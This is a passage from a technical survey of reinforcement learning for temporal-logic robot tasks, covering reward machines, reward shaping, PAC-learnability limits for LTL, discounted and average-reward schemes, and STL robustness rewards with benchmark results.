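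Some LTL formulas can be translated into deterministic Büchi automata, which involve no nondeterministic choices. In one test, a standard tool did this for 315 of 1,000 random formulas. But in the worst case, constructing a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### A reward with the right optimum

Hahn and colleagues (2018) also correct the reward. They start from the product with a suitable limit-deterministic automaton, choose a number ζ between 0 and 1, and add a state t that the robot cannot leave. Whenever the product would take an accepting transition, it does so with probability ζ and goes to t with probability 1 − ζ. The reward is 1 for reaching t and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, a policy's expected return is its probability of reaching t.

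For a policy π, write sat(π) for the probability that its run in the product is accepting, and p_ζ(π) for the probability of reaching t. Let f(π) be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. Then

sat(π) ≤ p_ζ(π) ≤ sat(π) + (1 − ζ) f(π).

The left-hand inequality holds because an accepting run takes infinitely many accepting transitions, and the probability of passing k of them without a diversion to t is ζᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. A run that would have failed can also end in t, but only through one of its finitely many accepting transitions, and (1 − ζ) f(π) bounds the probability of this. So if (1 − ζ) f(π) is smaller for every policy than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best, any policy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

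The value of ζ can change which policy the learner chooses. Suppose one policy always takes 20 accepting transitions and then fails, while a second satisfies the formula in half of its runs and takes no accepting transitions in the rest. The first reaches t with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9 and 0.18 for ζ = 0.99. The second reaches t with probability 0.5 for both values. The learner would therefore wrongly choose the first policy with ζ = 0.9 but correctly choose the second with ζ = 0.99.

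If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, since no failing policy can reach t with certainty. In practice, the scores of failing and satisfying policies can be too close to tell apart. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model with two strategies, one passing through a chain of accepting transitions into a dead end and the other reaching lasting acceptance later. After 20,000 episodes with a low ζ, Q-learning gave both the same estimated value. The estimate for the failing strategy fell to its true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999.

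Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead combine rewards with specially chosen discount factors. A policy that maximises the discounted return again maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and they state that a model-free algorithm using this scheme is guaranteed to converge to such a policy. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) addresses tasks that continue without resets, using algorithms that maximise average reward.

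### Why acceptance rewards are sparse

A reward for acceptance comes only after the whole task, so a warehouse robot that reaches the shelf and then wanders gets the same reward as one that never leaves the hall. The ζ scheme makes this worse for endless tasks because it gives a reward on average only once per 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions. Moving ζ towards 1 corrects the optimum but makes the reward rarer, from once in 100 accepting transitions at ζ = 0.99 to once in 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999.

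The learner does have something else to work with, since the designer wrote the automaton and can let the algorithm read it.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues develop this idea in *Reward Machines* (2020). They point out that algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box, even though someone had to program it. A reward machine is a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ), where U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the starting state, F is the set of terminal states, δᵤ changes the state according to the labels, and δᵣ gives each state its own reward function r(s, a, s′). In the simpler version, δᵣ assigns a number to each transition. The learner again works on pairs (s, u).

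A reward machine can specify how much reward to give, whereas an automaton's acceptance condition gives only a yes or no. In one task, a simulated running robot receives 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small amount at every step for the force it uses. A machine with one state can represent any Markov reward. With more states, the reward can depend on any pattern in the history that a finite automaton can recognise, including "a holds at every second step", which LTL cannot express. Unbounded counts, such as how many times the robot has ever visited the dock, are beyond a machine with finitely many states.

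Reward machines lack an acceptance condition for infinite runs. A reward machine for the patrol task can give a reward for each completed round, but maximising the sum of these rewards may favour a policy that completes rounds more often over one that completes them more reliably, as in the gambling example. This problem does not arise in the same form for finite tasks such as the delivery, though discounting still gives a quick success a higher return than a slow one.

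#### Counterfactual experience

Suppose that the robot, with a still needed, drives from the hall to the dock. An ordinary learner records a useless move: (hall, a needed) to (dock, a needed), reward 0. But the physical move would have been the same had the robot already visited the shelf, and the machine is known, so the learner can work out what it would have paid. It adds the experience (hall, b needed) to (dock, done), reward 1. In general, from one observed transition (s, a, s′) the method creates an experience for every machine state ū in U:

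⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences. Adding them to tabular Q-learning takes two lines of code. The algorithm still converges to an optimal policy because each created experience follows the true transition probabilities. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning. Sadigh and colleagues had already used the same fact in a more limited way, by sharing estimates of the transition probabilities across all automaton states.

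The method can greatly reduce the experience a robot needs. The randomly driving robot in the earlier example needed 10,000 runs on average to get its first real reward. If it also reaches the dock directly in 1% of runs, it gets its first counterfactual reward after about 100. In the lap-running task, the method averaged 9 laps per 1,000 steps by the end of training and clearly beat the alternatives, including plain learning on the product.

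Counterfactual experience helps only if the robot can stumble on a later stage of the task while working on an earlier one. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a task where this does not happen. The robot runs past a line of markers and earns the main reward only at the last one. It would need the same long run to reach that reward whatever the machine state, and counterfactual experience made little reliable difference.

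#### Reward shaping

Another use of the machine is to pay something before the task is complete. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and replaces the reward r with

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ automatically. They treat the machine itself as a small MDP in which every transition is available as an action, calculate the best return v(u) from each machine state, and set Φ = −v(u), with Φ = 0 in terminal states. Their example is a robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decoration. It has the same structure as the delivery, so their values for γ = 0.9 carry over, with v = 0.9 for "a needed" and v = 1 for "b needed":

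| What the machine does | Task reward | Added by shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in "a needed" | 0 | 0.09 |
| Moves from "a needed" to "b needed" | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in "b needed" | 0 | 0.1 |
| Moves from "b needed" to "done" | 1 | 1 |
| Moves from "a needed" to "failed" | 0 | 0.9 |
| Moves from "b needed" to "failed" | 0 | 1 |

Waiting earns a slightly higher reward once the robot has been to the shelf, and this small difference is the incentive to make progress. A robot that drives straight into zone c immediately collects 0.9 from shaping. The direct delivery (shelf, hall, dock) also collects 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.9 from shaping, plus 0.81 from the task, so it earns more in total. The method cannot give good and bad endings different potentials without losing the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. During training, however, a learner that has not yet found the delivery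 receives an immediate reward for entering the zone.

Shaping helped plain Q-learning and counterfactual experience in the grid worlds. It did not help in the continuous environments. In one of them, where the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order, shaping made every method worse when a single network learned all ten tasks.

### What the guarantee covers

The convergence results for these methods apply to a finite MDP and a table with one entry for each product state and action. The learner must try every action in every product state infinitely often. The labels must be correct, since one false "dock" label moves the automaton to "done" without a delivery. For endless tasks, ζ or the discount factor must also be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. The intractability results for long-run tasks stem from this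 dependence. The convergence results hold only in the limit of training and do not guarantee how good the policy is after any given number of steps.

A finite model lets researchers check the outcome separately. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning and similar algorithms on 21 small models, each with at most 122 states before pairing, and confirmed the learned probabilities using a model checker with full access to each model.

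Toro Icarte and colleagues note that Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to reach an optimal policy when it uses a neural network, as in deep Q-networks. Continuous states also undermine the argument for ζ, because the proof relies on a finite number of policies to ensure a gap between the best and the next best. The automaton still tracks the task correctly and the reward still favours satisfying the formula, but a model checker cannot measure how far a trained network falls short of the optimum without a model of the environment.

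In practice the tasks have also stayed fairly simple. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) observe in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* that generating the automaton takes a lot of computation and that the guarantees depend heavily on sufficient sampling. They find it unsurprising that practical examples of the automaton-and-product approach are typically limited to tasks such as reaching one region while avoiding another. They also note that reward machines built from LTL formulas require the same computation to generate the automaton.

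## What an online learner can and cannot guarantee for long-run tasks

An engineer cannot use a guarantee of convergence in the limit to decide when to stop training. It would be more useful to know how many training steps are enough for the policy to be probably close to the best one, but for most LTL formulas, no algorithm can guarantee such a number without prior knowledge of the environment.

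### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard form of this guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. The algorithm collects N samples, each a state, an action and the next state, and returns a policy. In every finite MDP, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best achievable. N may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

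*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the formula. The formula a ∧ X a, "at the shelf now and at the next step", is finitary with H = 2. F a and G ¬c are not finitary, because the robot may first reach the shelf or enter the zone after any number of steps. The warehouse task F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c and the patrol task GF a ∧ GF b are not finitary either, so they have no PAC algorithm, even for a learner that can place the robot in any state and try any action there.

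### A rare failure

Suppose the task is G ¬c alone and the robot drives past the zone forever, choosing at each step between an east aisle that never leads into c and a west aisle that leads into c with probability 0.001.

- A learner that samples the west aisle 1,000 times sees no entry into c with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.
- A policy that always takes the west aisle avoids c for n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 0.00005 by n = 10,000 and tends to 0, so the policy satisfies G ¬c with probability 0.
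- Suppose that the robot earns 1 for every step before it enters c, with discount factor 0.99, and scale the return so that never entering c scores 1. The west aisle scores (1 − 0.99) × Σₜ (0.99 × 0.999)ᵗ = 0.01/(1 − 0.98901) ≈ 0.91.

The best and worst policies for the formula differ by only 0.09 in discounted value, so a learner that maximises discounted reward to within ε = 0.1 could return either.

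Now imagine a second warehouse in which the two aisles have swapped roles. Until the robot enters c, its data cannot distinguish the two warehouses. No policy suits both, since an endless run uses at least one aisle infinitely often, and in one of the warehouses that aisle is the dangerous one. A learner that has seen no entry must therefore choose badly at least half the time in one of them. If the dangerous aisle fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no entry in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC algorithm thus needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

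N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

Yang and colleagues derive this bound from a similar pair of environments, in which one action eventually leads to a state h and the other to a state q. With δ = 0.05, N must be at least 2,302 for p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million for p = 0.000001, and no single N is large enough for every p.

The proof then extends to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a sequence of labels that satisfies (or violates) it if repeated forever, but after any finite number of repetitions, some continuation gives the opposite result. For G ¬c, the sequence is "not in c, not in c, …", and the continuation is an entry into c. Yang and colleagues label the states of their two environments with such sequences, so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h.

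They also tested learning algorithms from earlier work, including one by Bozkurt and colleagues, on the task F h. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply. An engineer who doesn't know p cannot tell how much training is enough.

### Deadlines and discounts

The most direct solution is to use a finitary formula, such as "do not enter c in the next 1,000 steps". The west aisle then succeeds with probability 0.37 and the east aisle with probability 1, and a moderate number of samples can reveal the difference. A failure with probability 0.000001 per step may still go unnoticed, but over 1,000 steps it lowers the chance of success by only 0.1%. However, someone has to choose the deadline, and the guarantee does not extend past it. Switching to LTLf is not enough, because finite runs with no length limit can still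 reach the goal arbitrarily late.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses discounting for the same purpose. In discounted LTL, each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run. F_λ p has the value λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and G_λ p has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n. With λ = 0.99, the expected value of G_λ ¬c for the west aisle is 0.91, as above.

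A PAC algorithm exists for this logic because late events hardly change the value. The algorithm picks a horizon T of at least log ε/log λ, using the largest λ in the formula, so that two runs with the same labels up to step T differ in value by at most ε. It then solves a T-step problem whose state includes the full history of labels. With ε = 0.1, T is 230 for λ = 0.99 and about 23,000 for λ = 0.9999. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the west aisle's score from 0.91 to 0.09, but the score would be high again if failure were rarer.

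Discounting also changes what the formula means. The value of a conjunction is the lower of its two parts, so F_λ b ∧ G_λ ¬c is worth the lower of λⁿ and 1 − λᵐ, where n is the step at which the robot reaches the dock and m is the step at which it enters the zone. If λ = 0.99 and the robot reaches the dock at step 50, the reaching part is worth 0.61. If the robot then enters the zone at step 100, the safety part is worth 0.63, so the whole formula is still worth 0.61, the same as if the robot had stayed out. A designer who wants safety to take priority would have to express that priority another way.

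Alur and colleagues show that an optimal policy may need unlimited memory when operators have different discount factors, for instance to remember how long the robot waited at the start. If all operators share one factor, a reward machine can compute the value and finite memory is enough.

### Average reward

Unlike a discounted sum, the average reward per step over an infinite run is not affected by any finite part of the run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) translates every LTL formula into an average-reward problem whose optimal policies also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

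The reward needs memory. The proof uses the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise wait where it is. Every successful run ends with the car waiting forever, so under a memoryless reward its average is the reward for one step of waiting. A car that waits forever without visiting the station has the same average, so no memoryless reward can distinguish the two.

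A reward machine supplies the memory, but the obvious design fails. It would give a reward of 1 per step whenever the robot is in a part of the product MDP where it can stay forever and satisfy the formula. For the patrol GF a ∧ GF b, that part includes the shelf, so a robot that parks there forever would receive the full reward. The corrected machine gives an average reward of 1 only if the robot eventually commits to one accepting pattern with a single fixed action in each state. Le and colleagues first explain this for a designer who knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and then remove the need to know which transitions are possible.

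They also give an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems and converges to an optimal policy for any finite MDP with unknown transition probabilities. The guarantee holds only in the limit of training, as the impossibility theorem requires.

This differs from the schemes in the previous section, where the designer fixes ζ or a discount factor before training. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls those "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives, because their optimal policies match the formula's only as the settings approach a limit that no one can reach. Yang and colleagues conjecture that each such objective is PAC-learnable at a fixed setting. The guarantee would then apply to the substitute objective, and the gap between that objective and the formula would remain.

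### Knowing something about the environment

A PAC guarantee for the original formula becomes possible if the learner knows a suitable fact about the environment. Published results assume one of the following:

- the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min, or a lower bound on it (Brázdil and colleagues, 2014; Ashok and colleagues, 2019)
- the time the MDP takes to reach a steady state (Fu and Topcu, 2014), or its mixing time (Perez and colleagues, 2023)
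- the expected conditional distance, roughly the number of steps to the target in runs that reach it (Svoboda and colleagues, 2024).

If the engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min = 0.001, then 2,995 trips through an aisle without an entry into c are enough to call the aisle safe with 95% confidence, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05. The conclusion depends entirely on that assumption, because an aisle that fails once in 100,000 trips would pass the same test 97% of the time. A policy that used such an aisle forever would eventually fail. It is hard to see how an engineer could get a trustworthy value of p_min for a physical robot.

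Ashok and colleagues also offer a weaker option for formulas that require something to happen eventually. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm returns a policy and the ε it established, which can be 1, making the guarantee worthless.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, replace the known p_min with a series of guesses. They assume a finite MDP with known states, actions, starting state and target states but unknown transition probabilities, and a simulator that the learner can reset. The task is to maximise the probability of reaching a target.

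In stage k, the algorithm sets ε, δ and its guess for p_min to 1/2ᵏ. It runs enough simulations to build a partial model, computes lower and upper bounds on the best probability of success, and returns a policy. Once the guess is no larger than the true p_min (stage 10 for p_min = 0.001), each stage has a PAC guarantee. Later, ε also falls below the difference between the best policy and the next best, which is positive because the algorithm considers only finitely many policies. From then on, any policy within ε of the best is optimal. The values of δ add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a suboptimal policy.

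This guarantee is stronger than ordinary convergence, which allows every policy to be slightly suboptimal. It is also stronger than the "regret-free" guarantee of Majumdar and colleagues (2025), which Palasamudram and colleagues say permits infinitely many suboptimal policies. But the learner cannot detect when it has made its last mistake. The worst-case bound on the difference between policies is also tiny. For four states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.001, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁵, and 1/2ᵏ does not become that small until stage 184.

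In tests on nine standard benchmarks, with some practical changes to the algorithm, the policies settled much sooner, at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16, so a user would have had the right policy long before there was good evidence for it. The same approach extends in principle to all LTL formulas, because maximising the probability of satisfaction amounts to maximising the probability of reaching product states from which satisfaction is certain. The method builds an explicit model of the MDP, and a version without such a model is left to future work.

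### A formula combined with an ordinary reward

Even a perfect learner may return a useless policy if the formula is the whole objective. For example, a delivery robot that drives to the charger and stays there satisfies GF charger ("always return to the charger") with probability 1, because the formula doesn't require it to deliver any parcels between visits.

In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the policy with the highest ordinary reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. If each delivered parcel earns a reward of 1, the robot that delivers and recharges ranks above the one that never leaves the charger.

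Such a best policy may not exist. Suppose the robot goes to charge with probability η after each delivery, and its battery is not part of the model. Any η above 0 satisfies GF charger with probability 1, and a smaller η leaves more time for parcels, but η = 0 violates the formula. Any policy with η above 0 can therefore be improved slightly by charging less often. Adding a deadline for recharging, or including the battery level in the state, would fix this.

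#### Eventual discounting

To combine the two objectives, the learner also needs a numerical value for satisfying the formula. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and applies the discount factor γ only at those visits. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however much time passes between them.

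This removes the incentive, described in the previous section, to gamble on frequent acceptance. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to keep reaching acceptance has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, however slowly it does so. A policy that reaches acceptance at every step in half of its runs and never in the rest has a value of 50. A policy's value multiplied by 1 − γ equals its probability of reaching the extra state t in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues with ζ = γ, so both schemes favour the same policies.

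Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that eventually fail. If the patrol uses the west aisle once per round, a failing run completes about 1,000 rounds first. With O = 1,000, the bound is 2 for γ = 0.999, which is no information at all, and 0.02 for γ = 0.99999. In a finite MDP, O is finite but unknown. With infinitely many policies it can be infinite, because some policies may succeed for arbitrarily long before failing. Voloshin and colleagues accept that the problem is not PAC-learnable and suspect that this difficulty is unavoidable without strong assumptions.

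#### Cycle experience replay

Shah and colleagues add the two values together, with a weight w on the formula's. They prove that a policy with the highest total also maximises the formula's value if

w > (R_max − R_min)/(g(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, γ is the ordinary discount factor, and g is a lower bound on how far other policies fall below the maximum value for the formula. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, w must exceed 200 if g = 0.5 and 10,000 if g = 0.01. The designer usually doesn't know g, or whether it is positive at all, so Shah and colleagues tune w by experiment.

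The formula's reward is also sparse, and a learner that finds the ordinary reward first may never search for the sparse one. Cycle experience replay addresses this by rewarding partial progress. The algorithm lists every path through the automaton that leads to an accepting state, or from one accepting state to the next, without repeating any other state. After each episode, it computes how much of each path the robot completed, assigns a reward of 1/k for each new step on a path of k steps, and uses the path with the largest total reward.

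Suppose the task is to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions forever while avoiding a blue one. A robot that has visited red and then green has completed one of two steps on the path "red, then green and yellow together" and two of three on the path "red, green, yellow", so it receives the larger fraction, 2/3. Choosing the path afterwards matters because some paths are physically impossible, such as one that requires the robot to be in two separate regions at once.

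Shah and colleagues tested this on a point moving in a plane and on two simulated robot tasks. Their policies averaged between 1.8 and 2.6 accepting visits per run. Policies trained on the ordinary reward plus the unshaped formula reward averaged 0.0 in all three environments, although they collected more ordinary reward. The weight had a sharp effect in the plane:

| Weight w | Accepting visits | Ordinary reward |
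|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

With the two lower weights, the learner ignored the formula. A policy trained with cycle experience replay on the formula alone made 2.2 visits and collected 27.4, so the combined objective improved on simply satisfying the formula. Two visits in a finite run are only indirect evidence about a task that requires infinitely many.

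### Robots whose tasks end

Most robot tasks end, but the impossibility theorem is irrelevant to them only if the designer fixes the end in advance. The progress tracker of Brindise and colleagues marks each part of a formula as true, false or "open" during a run. A delivery with no time limit can stay open indefinitely. With a limit of ten minutes and one decision per second, every run has a result within 600 steps, so the task is finitary and PAC algorithms exist for it.

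However, those algorithms need a finite number of states, and their sample bounds grow with that number. The robot arm from the first section has 10¹⁴ cells, far too many for the bounds to be useful, and a neural network that takes camera images as input has no enumerated set of states. For such robots, the theorem matters less than the ordinary difficulty of training.

A small failure rate per shift matters more for safety rules, because these rules usually still apply after the task ends. A policy that keeps out of zone c in 99% of shifts has about an 8% chance of staying out for 250 shifts. Raising that chance to 95% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 shifts. Confirming that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 14,600 shifts without a failure, or 58 years at 250 shifts a year. A simulator can run the shifts much faster, but the result depends on whether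 failures are as rare in the simulator as on the real robot.

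## Rewards that measure how well a formula is satisfied

A reward given only when a formula is satisfied does not distinguish a near miss from no attempt. Robustness in signal temporal logic (STL) measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, so a learner can use it to improve before its first success. But a robustness reward also requires memory of the trajectory so far, and the policy with the highest expected robustness may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

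### Calculating robustness

Every basic STL statement can take the form μ ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the state. "Within 1 m of the shelf", for example, becomes 1 − d_a ≥ 0. The robustness of a formula at time t follows from the robustness of its parts:

- For μ ≥ 0, it is the value of μ at time t.
- For ¬φ, it is minus the robustness of φ.
- For φ₁ ∧ φ₂, it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ₁ ∨ φ₂ the larger.
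- For G_[a,b] φ, it is the smallest robustness of φ at any time from t + a to t + b, and for F_[a,b] φ the largest.
- For φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂, take each time t′ in the window and find the smaller of two numbers: the robustness of φ₂ at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ₁ up to t′. The result is the largest value over all t′.

A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it. Take a simple task with a one-minute limit:

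F_[0,60](d_a ≤ 1) ∧ G_[0,60](d_c ≥ 0.5).

Suppose the robot comes as close as 0.4 m to the shelf and 0.7 m to the zone. "Eventually" takes the margin at the best moment, which for the shelf is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. "Always" takes the margin at the worst moment, which for the zone is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the run scores 0.2. The run would still satisfy the formula if every distance were off by less than 0.2 m.

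### Masking

If the policy improves and the robot comes within 0.1 m of the shelf, the shelf's margin rises to 0.9, but the score stays at 0.2 because it is the smaller of the two margins. The same happens over time. A minute at ten steps per second contains 600 states, and usually only one of them determines the score.

Masking can do more harm when the robot violates the formula. A robot that keeps well away from the zone but stops 3 m from the shelf scores 1 − 3 = −2. A distance cannot be negative, so the zone's margin never falls below −0.5, and a robot that drives through the zone to reach the shelf scores −0.5. Both runs violate the formula, but the one that endangers people gets the higher reward. The designer can rescale the margins, but this means choosing weights by hand again.

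### Why the score depends on history

As with LTL tasks, the score depends on more than the robot's current position. Two robots at the same spot in the hall will probably get different scores if only one has already visited the shelf.

For this formula, remembering the time and the two closest approaches so far would be enough. Other formulas need more memory. If the robot must report to the hall between 10 and 30 seconds after every visit to the dock, each visit needs its own timer, because a report at second 12 is in time for a visit at second 0 but too early for one at second 5.

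Aksaray and colleagues (2016) added a window of past states to the current state and applied Q-learning to short tasks with at most two layers of temporal operators. The number of possible windows grows quickly with the window's length. On a grid of 100 cells where the robot can stay put or move to one of four neighbours, there are up to 100 × 5⁴ = 62,500 possible windows of five positions and about 195 million of ten. Later work, also limited to two-layer formulas, replaced the window with flags that record which parts of the formula the robot has satisfied.

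Li and colleagues (2017) used a related logic, truncated LTL, and took the robustness of a whole finite run as the reward. This avoids scoring unfinished runs, but the learner has to work out which of its many actions raised or lowered that single number.

Scoring the unfinished run at every step gives more frequent feedback but can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose one robot parks 1.1 m from the shelf, behind a barrier, and scores −0.1 at each of 100 steps. Another spends 50 steps driving round the barrier, scoring −2 at each, then reaches the shelf and scores 0.5 at each of the other 50. The totals are −10 and −75, so the first robot scores higher even though it never completes the task.

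### Choosing the times first

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the times that an STL formula does not specify. For example, F_[0,160] A ∧ F_[0,160] B does not fix when, or in which order, the robot visits A and B. Fixing a schedule, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, turns the task into a series of ordinary goals.

Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO) splits the formula into places to reach at a chosen time and conditions to maintain over an interval. A high-level search proposes the times, and a low-level policy receives them as input, along with the current time, the number of subgoals completed and flags for any violations. The policy is rewarded for approaching and completing each subgoal and for finishing the task, is penalised for violations, and receives the robustness score at the end. The search favours times for which the policy's value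 estimate is high.

Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on ten formulas in each of five simulated environments. The baselines included a recurrent network trained on robustness, the flag method, and a version of Aksaray and colleagues' method that stored the whole trajectory. For each starting state, every baseline made ten attempts and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO made a single attempt.

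TGPO succeeded in 87.5% of runs on a point moving in a plane, compared with 84.1% for the whole-trajectory method. The gap was much wider on harder systems. TGPO reached 86.5% on a quadrotor and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, where most baselines stayed below 10%. The four-legged robot already had a trained walking controller, so its policy only had to choose waypoints.

Tests with parts of the reward removed, all on the moving point, show where the improvement came from:

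| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Final robustness only | 11.7% |
| Plus penalty for violations | 46.9% |
| Plus penalty and reward for completed subgoals | 49.8% |
| Plus penalty and distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty and the distance term, and the policy learned very little from robustness alone. The distance term is usable because the schedule determines which goal is current. TGPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five time variables and left out formulas that contain "or" or require something to recur within a time limit.

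### Reward machines with clocks

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (August 2026) builds the memory by translating the formula into a timed automaton, which has a clock as well as states. When the formula creates a new obligation with a deadline, the automaton starts another copy of itself with the clock at zero. The learner observes a list of these copies, each with its clock reading and the probability of being in each automaton state. The method uses probabilities because it treats a measurement near a threshold as uncertain. The reward at each step is a fixed amount r times the total probability of being in accepting states.

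The paper proves that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a run has return 1 only if it earns the full reward at every step, and a delivery earns nothing until it is complete. With the paper's example value r = 0.1, the discount factor before completion is 0.99, so a policy that always completes the delivery after 20 steps has a return of only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The theorem does not apply to such a policy. A return below 1 gives only a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction.

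In the experiments, the task was to move a cart, a robot arm or a robot hand past 3 on a scaled axis, then past −3, without leaving the interval from −6 to 6. A harder version also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to either side. The baselines used robustness as the reward and had memory from either a recurrent network or the last 5, 50 or 500 observations.

On the easier task, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the baselines were competitive in only one of the five environments. On the harder task, the baselines did substantially worse, while the reward machine's policies remained optimal or nearly so. The list held at most 50 copies. A formula with many overlapping deadlines could exceed that limit, and the method treats any further obligation as a failure.

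### Gradients through a simulator

The methods described so far learn by trying actions and comparing results. A differentiable simulator also computes how a small change in each action would change the next state. If the score is differentiable too, the chain rule gives the effect of each such change on the final score, even in a run that fails.

An exact minimum passes this gradient only to the margin that decides the score. A smooth minimum spreads it:

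smin(z₁, z₂) = −(1/β) log(e^(−βz₁) + e^(−βz₂)).

For the margins 0.6 and 0.2, β = 10 gives a score of 0.198, and the shelf gets only 2% of the gradient's weight. With β = 1, the shelf gets 40%, but the score is −0.31 even though the run satisfies the formula. Lowering β therefore reduces masking but makes the score less accurate.

Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, add that robustness gradients concentrate on a few critical steps and vanish over long trajectories. Their method, the STL-guided Stein variational policy gradient, trains 64 policies together. Each policy's update combines its own robustness gradient with those of policies that act similarly, and a repulsive term keeps the policies from becoming identical. Zheng and colleagues trained the policies on the smooth score and judged success with the exact one.

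The tasks used a small Crazyflie drone and a Panda robot arm. In "unlock", for instance, the drone must wait in region A for 0.6 seconds, enter region Q within the next 2 seconds and then return home. It must not enter Q before the wait is over. The baselines were two standard model-free algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), and TD-MPC2, which learns a model and plans with it. All three used dense rewards that Zheng and colleagues developed with a coding model. The table gives average success rates over six training runs:

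| Task | STL gradient | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, unlock | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Drone, go to the cued region | 71.9% | 14.0% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Drone, return a ball | 11.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drone, remove two of five pillars | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Arm, go to the cued region | 99.98% | 83.3% | 25.0% | 96.7% |
| Arm, return a ball | 35.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0.3% |

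The baselines did not have the simulator's gradients, so the table does not show how much the formula itself helped. In a better comparison, the same 64-policy method used gradients of the dense reward instead, and success fell to 45.2% on "unlock" and to zero on the drone's ball task. A single policy trained on the STL gradient never succeeded at "unlock", so using a population of policies mattered at least as much as the formula on that task.

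On the real drone, a policy for the cued-region task succeeded in 37 of 60 trials. A policy for a stricter version of the ball task sent the ball into the target twice in 60 trials, and the drone crashed after one of those.

#### Differentiable LTL

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) applies gradients to LTL, with an automaton supplying the memory. Its example of the difficulty is a car travelling at 10 m/s that must stop in a parking area 10 to 20 m ahead, without entering the grass beyond it. Constant braking at *a* m/s² stops the car after 50/*a* metres, so any *a* between 2.5 and 5 succeeds. An exact reward is 1 in this range and 0 outside it, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

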